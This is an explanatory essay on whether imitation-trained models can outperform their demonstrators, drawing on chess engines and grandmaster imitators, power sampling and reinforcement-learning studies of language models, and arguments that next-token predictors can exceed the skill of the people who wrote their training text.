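### Predicting moves and playing well

A model that predicts human moves more accurately doesn't necessarily play better. In Go, AlphaGo Zero beat a network that was better at predicting professionals' moves. In chess, Maia-3, a successor to Maia, holds the current record for predicting human moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that it predicts 57.1% of the moves in a test set of Lichess blitz games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. A model that predicts weak players more accurately also predicts more of their mistakes, so this figure doesn't measure how well Maia-3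 plays.

Monroe and colleagues built the same network design into Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, and trained it on games that Leela played against itself. This raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points, and Leela then defeated Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The design doesn't prevent very strong play, so the difference in strength has to come from the training data and the search that the engine adds.

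### Squeezing a search into one pass

Grandmasters often choose a move by calculation. They may reject a natural move because of a reply several moves later, but the game record contains only the move they played. An imitator that answers in a single pass has to learn to choose that move directly from the position.

Suppose a bishop sacrifice is possible in many positions that the network can't tell apart. The sacrifice wins in 30% of them, a quiet move is right in the other 70%, and a grandmaster who calculates always picks correctly. The network's loss is smallest when it gives the sacrifice a probability of 30% and the quiet move 70% in every position. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it is right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. If it always plays the most probable move, it chooses the quiet move and is right 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the network's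 mistakes but can't eliminate them, although the grandmaster made none.

Engines let us measure how much search adds to playing strength while the network's knowledge stays the same. The networks in AlphaZero and Leela learn to predict which moves the engine's own search will favor, so each in effect imitates a stronger player that includes the same network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament in which these engines played with and without search.

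| Engine | Plays the network's preferred move | Plays the move whose resulting position the network values most | Searches (400 simulations per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Without search, AlphaZero lost 693 points and Leela 566 compared with their full strength. Searching even one move ahead recovers part of the loss (middle column).

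Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much a network can learn from the results of a search. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion evaluations. They trained transformers to predict these evaluations, and the resulting player picks the move with the highest prediction, without searching. It can't rely on memorized positions, because nearly every new game leads to positions that were not in the training data.

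The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a tournament rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for the Stockfish engine that labeled its training data. By the Elo formula, the network should score about 8.5 points in 100 games against its teacher. Its Lichess rating was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost positions that programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, or that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

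Larger networks played better, with diminishing returns. A network with 9 million parameters was rated 2025, one with 136 million 2259, and the largest 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed, because a deeper network could in principle calculate more steps. Puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. They conclude that the networks still can't copy Stockfish perfectly, and that doing so may require changes to the networks' design as well as more scale. They also think a method like theirs "is unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", the engine that supplies the answers.

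These results suggest that the grandmaster models were not limited by their size. The 9-million-parameter network has less than a fifth as many parameters and is rated hundreds of points higher, although the opponents and rating methods differ. Its advantages were that it received the board position directly as input and learned from a teacher that had evaluated every move.

### What a recorded move leaves out

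A game record shows which move a player chose, but not how much better it was than the alternatives or whether another move was just as good. Ruoss and colleagues measured the effect of this missing information by training three versions of a 9-million-parameter network on labels from the chess engine Stockfish. The first, a behavior clone, learned the engine's best move in each position. The second learned the chance of winning from each position, and the third learned the chance of winning after each legal move.

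| What the network learned | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Best move (behavior cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% |

The clone agreed with Stockfish almost as often as the second network did, but it solved far fewer puzzles. Solving a puzzle requires getting every move in a sequence right.

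The third network had about 29 times as many training labels as the other two, because a typical position has around 30 legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three the same amount of data, the results largely confirmed that the extra labels explained its lead. The clone and the second network, however, both had about 530 million labels from the start. Ruoss and colleagues think the clone did worse than the second network largely because it was trained only on the best move and learned nothing about the others. The comparison also isn't quite even, since a network that predicts values has to run once for each legal move before it chooses, and a clone runs only once.

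A model that imitates grandmasters faces the same problem as a clone of Stockfish, but with less informative training data. Grandmasters are weaker than Stockfish, and the data includes only one move per position, even when several are equally good. That move may reflect the player's taste.

Game records also include the result, which is a further clue to which moves are good. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess games to predict both the move a person would play and who would win. People do not always choose the move that leads to the best predicted result. The researchers then simulated games between human-like players and replaced a small number of one side's moves. At every skill level, substituting the move with the best predicted result for a human player helped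 more than substituting Stockfish's top move.

Stockfish's move is the best one if perfect play follows it, but a player who can't find the follow-up may do better with a simpler move. The same could be true of a model that copies grandmasters, because it may reproduce the first move of a plan but not the later ones. A weak player's moves seldom depend on such precise follow-ups. Training on results goes beyond imitation, but the experiment suggests that part of the value of strong players' games comes from how the moves fit together, which a move-by-move copy can lose.

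### Few games at the top

Most players are of middling strength, so most recorded games are too. Monroe and colleagues had to resample their Lichess data to give every skill level equal weight, and Narayanan and colleagues drew their training positions evenly from ratings between 400 and 2800. A model that imitates the very best players has less data, because it can learn only from the games they played in their careers.

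Across the ten grandmaster models, a model's score correlates strongly with the number of games collected (about 0.92) and only weakly with the grandmaster's rating (about 0.18). The model of Carlsen, the strongest of the ten players, scored slightly lower than the model of Giri, who had the lowest average rating. The Bologna researchers point to the amount of data as a main limit, since the model with the fewest games came last.

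In earlier work that *Mixture of Masters* summarizes, researchers tuned Maia networks to individual Lichess players. A tuned network predicted a player's moves better than the general one only when it had at least 5,000 games to learn from, and tuning on 1,000 games could make the predictions worse. Ruoss and colleagues found that with only 10,000 games in the training set, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to fit the particular games instead of general patterns. Few of the ten grandmasters have more than 10,000 games, although their models had already learned the basics from millions of Lichess games.

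However, more data can't fully solve the problem. A model trained on ChessBench's 15.3 billion labels from a very strong teacher still finished 412 points behind that teacher. The best of the grandmaster models, which had the second-largest collection of games, fell about 34 points short of a perfect score and scored only about 8 points higher than the worst.

### Fewer mistakes to average out

Strong players make fewer scattered mistakes than weak ones, so greedy play has fewer to remove. The network also adds its own mistakes by misjudging positions. These don't become rarer when the demonstrators improve, and could become more common if stronger players' moves are harder to predict without calculation.

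Suppose a network plays the move its demonstrators would most commonly choose, which is the right one except in the 20% of positions it misjudges, whoever it copies. It will be far better than demonstrators who choose wrongly in 60% of positions, if their mistakes are scattered among different moves, and far worse than demonstrators who choose wrongly in only 5%. The network matches its demonstrators when their scattered mistakes are as common as its own, so a better network can match stronger demonstrators. On this account, we would expect ratings like those of Maia and the ChessFormers, which are high relative to weak players and low relative to strong ones.

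The mistakes strong players make may also be more alike, since they learn the same openings and study with the same engines. *Mixture of Masters* reports that each of its ten grandmasters' five most common openings come from the same seven types, out of 496 in the Lichess classification. An earlier program identified players from their moves, ignoring the first 15. It was right 85% of the time for amateurs, from a pool of 2,844, but only 31% of the time for high-ranked players. The program had trained only on amateurs, but a version that trained on high-ranked players did no better. In *Mixture of Masters*, each of the ten models predicted its own grandmaster's moves about 48% of the time, and the models tuned to the other nine did nearly as well on the same moves, at about 47%.

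This evidence is indirect because none of these experiments counted how often grandmasters make the same mistake in the same position. Players with similar styles could still make mistakes in different positions, and a vote among them would then remove some of those mistakes. A model that plays at about 1,400 may also be too weak to pick up the differences between two grandmasters, so its similar predictions for both could partly reflect its own weakness.

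## Drawing likelier answers from language models

Greedy play made imitators of weak chess players much stronger than the players they copied, and developers can lower a language model's temperature in the same way. But a chess move is a few characters long, while the solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of words, so choosing a likely word at each step doesn't always lead to a likely solution. Since 2025, researchers have looked for ways to favor answers that are likely as a whole, using only the model's own probabilities and no information about which answers are right.

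### Likely words and likely answers

Suppose a model starts an answer with word A 60% of the time and with word B 40% of the time. After A, there are ten equally likely endings, so each answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. After B, there is only one possible ending, so that answer has a probability of 0.4 and is the most likely, even though A is the more likely first word.

A temperature of 1/4 raises the probability of each word to the power 4. The first word is then A with probability 0.6^4 / (0.6^4 + 0.4^4), or 84%. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete answer instead:

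new p(answer) = p(answer)^α / [sum of p(answer)^α over all possible answers]

The exponent α is above 1. With α = 4, the ten answers that start with A contribute 10 × 0.06^4, or about 0.00013, to the sum, while the single answer that starts with B contributes 0.4^4, or 0.0256. The model then gives the B answer more than 99% of the time.

| Method | Answers starting with A | The answer starting with B |
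|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 84% | 16% |
| Greedy sampling | 100% | 0% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

If B leads to the right answer and the ten endings after A are ten different mistakes, the power distribution makes a correct answer much more likely. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes this situation, in which a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong one but still usually gives a wrong one because there are so many. But if the ten endings were ten wordings of the same correct answer, the power distribution would reduce that answer's probability to almost zero. Counting votes for each final answer, whatever its wording, would avoid that problem.

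*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example. Asked for 2 + 2, an imaginary model plans its answer 40% of the time and guesses the other 60%. It is right 95% of the time when it plans and 55% of the time when it guesses, or 71% overall. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 makes it guess more often but makes each guess more reliable, so it is right about 74% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 makes it right 86% of the time, because the planned correct answer is the most likely complete answer.

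### Power sampling step by step

Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly for a real model, because that requires a sum over every text the model could write. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only compares two texts at a time, so the sum is the same for both and cancels out.

Their program works in blocks of 192 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes:

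1. The model writes a block at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. The model rewrites everything from that position to the end of the block, again at a temperature of 1/4.
4. The program compares the two versions and decides whether to keep the new one.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the model moves on to the next block, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

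The decision in step 4 depends on a ratio:

ratio = [p(new) / p(old)]^4 × [q(old) / q(new)]

Here p is the base model's probability for the whole text so far, and q is the probability that low-temperature rewriting would produce that version. The program accepts the new version if the ratio is 1 or more, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. Low-temperature rewriting already favors some texts, and the second factor keeps them from getting that advantage twice.

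In the example with A and B, suppose the current text is one of the answers that start with A, and rewriting from the first word produces the B answer. The first factor is (0.4/0.06)^4, or about 1,975. Low-temperature rewriting produces that A answer 8.4% of the time and the B answer 16.5% of the time, so the second factor is about 0.51. The ratio is about 1,000, and the program accepts the B answer. The reverse move would have a ratio of about 1/1,000.

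The program can accept the B answer only if the model proposes it. Even if all ten rewrites started from the first word, the chance of B appearing in the first draft or a rewrite would be about 86%, compared with 99.5% under the true power distribution. In a long answer, most rewrites start well after the first word, so an early mistake is harder to undo.

The method needs no training and no answer key, but it takes extra computation. Karan and Du calculate that for answers averaging 679 tokens, the model has to generate about 8.8 times as many tokens as usual.

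### Results on three tests

Karan and Du tested power sampling on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming tasks graded by running the code (HumanEval), and 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). They compared it with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, low-temperature sampling, and the same models after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and used a common algorithm called GRPO. The table shows the percentage of questions each version got right with one answer per question.

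| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | |
| Temperature 1 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Temperature 1 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
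| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct** | | | |
| Temperature 1 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Most of the improvement on MATH500 came from lowering the temperature, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 13. Power sampling raised them by 25 and 21 points in total and came within 4 points of reinforcement learning.

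The method's lead over reinforcement learning on HumanEval means less, because the reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. It made Phi-3.5 worse at programming, so it is a weak baseline there. Phi-3.5 is also an instruction-tuned model, not a base model. The two Qwen models have identical scores on HumanEval and GPQA at a temperature of 1, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. On GPQA, a difference of one point is only two questions.

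Karan and Du also found that always favoring the most likely text is not ideal. On MATH500, α = 4 gave the best results of the values they tried, although accuracy changed little above α = 2.

### Faster versions

Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting by estimating the power distribution one word at a time. They prove that each word's new probability is proportional to

p(word)^α × [sum of p(continuation)^α over all continuations]

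Low-temperature sampling uses only the first part. The second measures whether the word leads to a few likely continuations or to many unlikely ones. In the example, it is 1 for B and 10 × 0.1^4 = 0.001 for A. Their program estimates this sum by having the model write eight trial continuations for each of the eight likeliest candidates. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this took 0.22 minutes per question, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's method, and raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8%.

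Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, kept the rewriting but limited it to places where the model's prediction of the next word was uncertain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this was up to 12.6 times faster than the original method, with similar or better accuracy on most tests. *Sharpen Without Search* trains the model to prefer likely answers, so it needs to write only one. On MATH500, this model's accuracy was up to 23 points higher than that of the model without this training at the same temperature.

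Having a model write several answers and choosing the most common final answer is simpler and can work as well. Ji and colleagues also tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 16 answers to each MATH500 problem. It got 78.9% right, more than any of the power-sampling methods and about the same as reinforcement learning. It works less well when the model's final answers vary too much or agree on the wrong one. With Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA, it scored 28.2%, while their version of power sampling scored 34.9%.

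### What the samplers select

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that these methods don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In Karan and Du's algorithm, the probabilities of two versions of a text usually differ so much that the program almost always keeps the likelier one, so it mostly moves toward likelier text.

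Talwar and colleagues found a similar problem with Power-SMC, a faster method that writes many partial answers in parallel and periodically replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the others. Starting with 64 partial answers, the program soon relied on about eight, and its final answers had only six different beginnings.

They then tried a method that isn't designed to match the power distribution. It generates 16 answers at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500, it scored within about a point of Power-SMC on all three models. On GPQA it did worse, but generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest average probability per token did slightly better than Power-SMC. So most of the gain seems to come from generating several answers and keeping a likely one.

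To test whether the power distribution itself is a good target, they trained models to match it. The training maximizes the average value, over the answers that the new model writes, of

α × log p(answer under the original model) − log p(answer under the new model)

This average is highest when the new model's distribution equals the power distribution. The score depends only on the original model's probabilities, so the training uses no information about which answers are correct. Talwar and colleagues could also measure how close each model came to the target, which is hard to do with a sampler.

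| Model and method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | | |
| Temperature 1/4 | 75.4 | 35.1 |
| Power-SMC | 76.9 | 35.8 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | 78.4 | 41.0 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct** | | |
| Temperature 1/4 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | 43.6 | 29.2 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B (base model)** | | |
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 | 31.4 |
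| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | failed | failed |

Sampling more closely from the power distribution clearly beat low-temperature sampling only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model already best suited to these tests. It improved Phi-3.5's score by two points on MATH500 and did not help it on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sampling faithfully from the power distribution improves on low-temperature sampling only when the original model is already reasonably well aligned with the task.

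The base model failed because it began writing answers that were far too short. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.00003, while one of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has about 0.001. The shorter answer is 37 times as likely, and raising both probabilities to the power α = 4 makes it almost two million times as likely. Talwar and colleagues point out that the samplers avoid this problem because they never reach the power distribution. Instruction tuning can also help, since it teaches a model how long an answer should be.

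The failure matters for the question of imitation because Qwen2.5-7B was the only one of the three models that had not been instruction-tuned. The study is also small, with three models and a limit of 1,564 tokens per answer. The finding that searching for likely answers can help a base model still stands, since Power-SMC beat low temperature on MATH500 by more than seven points.

Harder problems reduce the gain further. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Karan and Du's algorithm on two newer base models, using problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The ordinary sampling used for comparison had a temperature of 0.6, so it was already somewhat sharpened. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one answer each.

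| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling never beat greedy sampling by more than half a point. It also raised the share of the smaller model's answers that ended without a result from 12.2% to 22.4%. On MATH500, it still beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but scored about 10 points below reinforcement learning. Karan and Du's finding that power sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model, the difficulty of the problems and how effective the reinforcement learning was.

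### What reinforcement learning adds

If reinforcement learning only made a base model give its own good answers more often, the ability to produce them would already have come from imitation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

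Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any try. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. A second model that always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the others scores 60% at any k, so it is far better than the base model with one try but worse with 128.

Yue and colleagues found a pattern like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. The researchers also checked by hand the base model's reasoning on 25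 rarely solved problems that it got right at least once. They found a valid solution for 24 of them, so the base model's successes were mostly not lucky guesses.

They conclude that current reinforcement learning concentrates the base model's abilities and doesn't add new ones. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning beat its own base model however many tries each was given. This imitation learning, with an AI as the demonstrator, gave the student abilities that the base model didn't have.

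Pass@k is a generous measure, however. A model that finds the right solution once in 256 tries is useful only if someone can tell which solution is right, and reinforcement learning does this during training by rewarding correct answers. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was quite likely to write the reinforcement-learning model's answers, but they calculated this for only two problems. They left open whether training on a larger scale would eventually surpass the base model.

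Later studies have found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to find solutions it rarely or never found before. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the starting model solved none of 100 test problems from a family of invented puzzles in 128 tries each, so its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. After reinforcement learning in several stages, the model solved all of them. Liu, Diao and colleagues report in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a language model to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 tries, it found short solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024.

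*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens small steps that a model can already do and combines them into solutions it would not otherwise reach. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million tries. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the whole solution 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step sometimes, but saying that training merely concentrated its existing ability would understate the change.

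*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model learns nothing through ordinary reinforcement learning from a problem it never answers correctly, because there is nothing to reward. Training on easier problems first is one way around this. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both sides are partly right, because reinforcement learning mainly concentrates ability on problems the base model can already solve but may add new behavior near the edge of what it can do.

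On more familiar problems, the evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a model got wrong under greedy sampling before reinforcement learning but solved afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them on a single random try and all 29 within 64 tries. The study also found that longer training can produce modest real improvements in reasoning.

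The changes can also be confined to a few words. Zhang, Lu and colleagues let the base model write each AIME answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised it to 13.2%. With the same opening, using the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement raised accuracy to only 14.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the trained model's choices, although the base model could continue from them.

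### Comparing models with the people who wrote the text

A model that outperforms its own ordinary samples may still not outperform the people it learned from. Unlike an exact imitator, a real base model makes mistakes of its own, such as getting a calculation wrong that a person would have done correctly or losing track of a long argument. Some of the gain from power sampling could come from removing these mistakes, which would only bring the model closer to the human level.

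The chess experiments could rate models and players on the same scale. The language model experiments have no such scale, because nobody gave the same problems to the people whose writing the models learned from. It isn't clear who those people would be, since a base model's training text includes both expert solutions and confused forum posts. The tests allow a comparison only with the people who wrote the questions and answers. Guo and colleagues' best score on GPQA was 42.4%, so the model disagreed with the experts who wrote the test on most questions, and even a perfect score would show only that it matched them.

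Like a majority vote, power sampling makes shared misconceptions more frequent. With α = 4, a wrong answer 1.5 times as common as the right one becomes about five times as common. Ji and colleagues warn that their method could strengthen a model's biases as effectively as its mathematical reasoning. The published tests are weak evidence about this risk because they mostly use mathematics, programming and science questions, where a wrong answer is more likely to be a slip than a popular belief.

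### Why the leading systems don't settle the question

The best AI systems of 2026 do far better than these small models, but they are poor evidence of what imitation can achieve on its own. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) note in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that the developers of frontier models have added reinforcement learning with task rewards to their training. Ji and colleagues say that this kind of training largely defines the current frontier in reasoning. When such a system scores highly, we can't tell from the score how much it learned from human text and how much from being rewarded for correct answers.

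Yue and colleagues' results might suggest that most of a model's skill comes from imitation, but their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they didn't test the long, large-scale training that the leading developers use. Even if reinforcement learning only concentrated existing ability, the rewards would still determine which of its answers the model favors. Mittal and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning. Rewarding only likely answers gave limited gains on mathematics problems, while adding a reward for correct answers gave larger and more stable gains.

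The same problem affects models that were never trained on rewards themselves. If a developer trains a model only to imitate text written by a system that learned from rewards, the model's ability still comes partly from that system's outcome-based training.

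## What a predictor of human text may know beyond its writers

Power sampling brings out answers to which a model already gives a fairly high probability. A model may also have learned things that rarely appear in its output at any temperature, because its training rewards accurate predictions of what people write, whether or not they write well. To predict the moves of both chess masters and beginners, it has to learn about good and bad moves, but it then plays like the player it seems to be copying.

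### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the task of predicting human text doesn't limit a model to the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes followed by the primes themselves, such as "64777, 211, 307". The writer only had to pick 211 and 307 and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 64777 to predict what comes next, which is much harder. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do this, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPTs (OpenAI's language models) to manage it either.

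There are 143 three-digit primes. A model that has learned only that the first factor is one of them, and gives each the same probability, has a loss of ln 143, or about 5, on that factor. A model that can factor the number, and has learned that the page lists the smaller prime first, has a loss near 0. Training therefore favors the ability to factor, although the writer never had to factor anything.

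This is consistent with the proof that an exact imitator only matches the average of its demonstrators, because the proof compares the imitator with people in the same situation, and the writer of the list knew the primes before the product. An exact imitator of such pages could factor numbers that their writers couldn't. Medical records could have a similar effect because they give a patient's symptoms before the test results. A doctor copies the results from the laboratory's report, while a model has to predict them from the symptoms. Yudkowsky also mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, where perhaps nobody could have predicted what came next. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against a human ceiling.

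Yudkowsky also argues that someone who can predict exactly which mistakes a person will make isn't limited to that person's ability, just as an actress can play a character less clever than she is. He concludes that GPTs have a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they came to think the way people do.

### What the loss doesn't settle

Critics on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's post appeared, accepted that text prediction isn't limited to human ability but disputed what he inferred from this. One reviewer distinguished the claim that human ability isn't enough to predict text perfectly, which is true, from the claim that the training task is harder than being human. According to this reviewer, Yudkowsky fell back on the first claim in the comments.

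One reason to reject the second claim is that the human brain also learns partly by predicting sensory input. The skill needed for that task has no upper limit either, since predicting everything a person could observe would require understanding all of physics.

We can also infer little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. Suppose each player in rock-paper-scissors receives the opponent's move in advance, but in a code that is almost impossible to break. Perfect play would be extremely hard, yet a player who ignores the code and picks at random still wins a third of the time. A language model with a good but imperfect loss may likewise have learned none of the hardest parts of its task.

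Limited computing power also affects what a model learns from human mistakes. Some mistakes are random, and predicting them would take enormous computation for a tiny gain. Others are systematic, and the way to predict them with the least computation is often to reason as the person did. A model may therefore learn to copy human reasoning, even though a better method would score higher in training.

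One reply proposed a test to tell which has happened. A model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts the text of a person who thinks through the story step by step and reaches a forecast. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. The reply's author expected each method to do better in some ways, and expected copying to matter more for most useful work until models become far more capable.

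### Inferring who is writing

A model that has learned what the best writers would write still has to predict what everyone else would write. It infers the kind of writer from the text so far and continues at that level.

Suppose a chess model has learned from two equally common groups of players. Strong players blunder on 5% of their moves and weak ones on 30%. The model sees a player make ten moves without a blunder, which happens with probability 0.95^10, or 0.599, for a strong player and 0.70^10, or 0.028, for a weak one. The probability that the player is strong is then

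0.599 / (0.599 + 0.028) = 95%

A weak player is six times as likely to blunder as a strong one, so each blunder divides the odds that the player is strong by six. Two blunders reduce those odds from about 21:1 to about 0.59:1, a probability of 37%. The table also shows how often an exact imitator would blunder on its next move.

| What the model has seen | Probability that the player is strong | Chance that the next move is a blunder |
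|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 17.5% |
| Ten clean moves | 95% | 6.1% |
| Ten clean moves and one blunder | 78% | 10.5% |
| Ten clean moves and two blunders | 37% | 20.7% |

When the model plays the game itself, its own moves count as evidence of the player's skill. After two accidental blunders, it blunders more than three times as often as before, although its ability to predict strong players has not declined. An imitator should do this, because games that contain blunders usually go on to contain more. A test that begins with a clumsy question or a poor move may therefore measure the kind of writer the prompt suggests rather than what the model could do with another prompt. This is one reason people explicitly ask models for expert-level work.

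### A chess model's estimate of skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games and looked for such an estimate inside them. The text contained only the moves, not the players' ratings.

He then trained a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time when it used the larger network's internal state between the 25th and 35th moves. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was right 69.3% of the time, so some of the information is easy to get from the text, but training added a lot.

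A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen averaged the network's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. While the network played, he added this difference to its state to make it act as if the players were stronger, or subtracted it to make it act as if they were weaker. Each version played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level, some from the normal starting position and others from the position after 20 random moves. The table gives the scores in percent.

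| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill estimate raised | Skill estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Lowering the larger network's estimate of the players' skill weakened its play by the equivalent of about 490 rating points in games from the normal start. Raising the estimate in games that began with random moves improved play by about 230 points. Karvonen thinks the second result is probably because random moves look like those of weak players, so the network continues as if both sides were weak. When he ran the probe on 4,000 games that began with random moves, it classified 99.4% as low-skill.

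The network thus plays below its ability after an odd opening, and a small change can partly restore its play. This result is much weaker evidence that the network is more skilled than its demonstrators. From the normal start, raising the estimate added only 2.7 points, and Karvonen reports the best result from a search over settings, so part of that gain may be luck. He suggests that the network had little room to improve because its training games were already played by stronger players than itself, with an average rating of 1,690.

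### Whether the pooled knowledge is within reach

A language model learns from many more kinds of people than a chess model does, and no one person has all the knowledge in its training text. A LessWrong contributor has suggested that a model trained on many people's writing might consist of one superhuman reasoner plus a list of limits for each kind of writer. When it writes as a high-school student, it would use everything it has learned and leave out whatever a student wouldn't know. An unusual prompt or a little further training might remove the limits.

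The same contributor and a colleague later listed other things such a model might learn. They described all of them as speculative and probably wrong in detail.

| What the model might learn | What further training might do |
|---|---|
| A separate model of each kind of writer, which the context selects | Produce a slightly different kind of writer |
| A map of possible writers, with particular knowledge and skills attached to each place on it | Struggle to combine skills attached to different places |
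| One broad model of the world, plus reasoning about what the writer knows and believes | Make the model write as someone who knows everything, with superhuman results |
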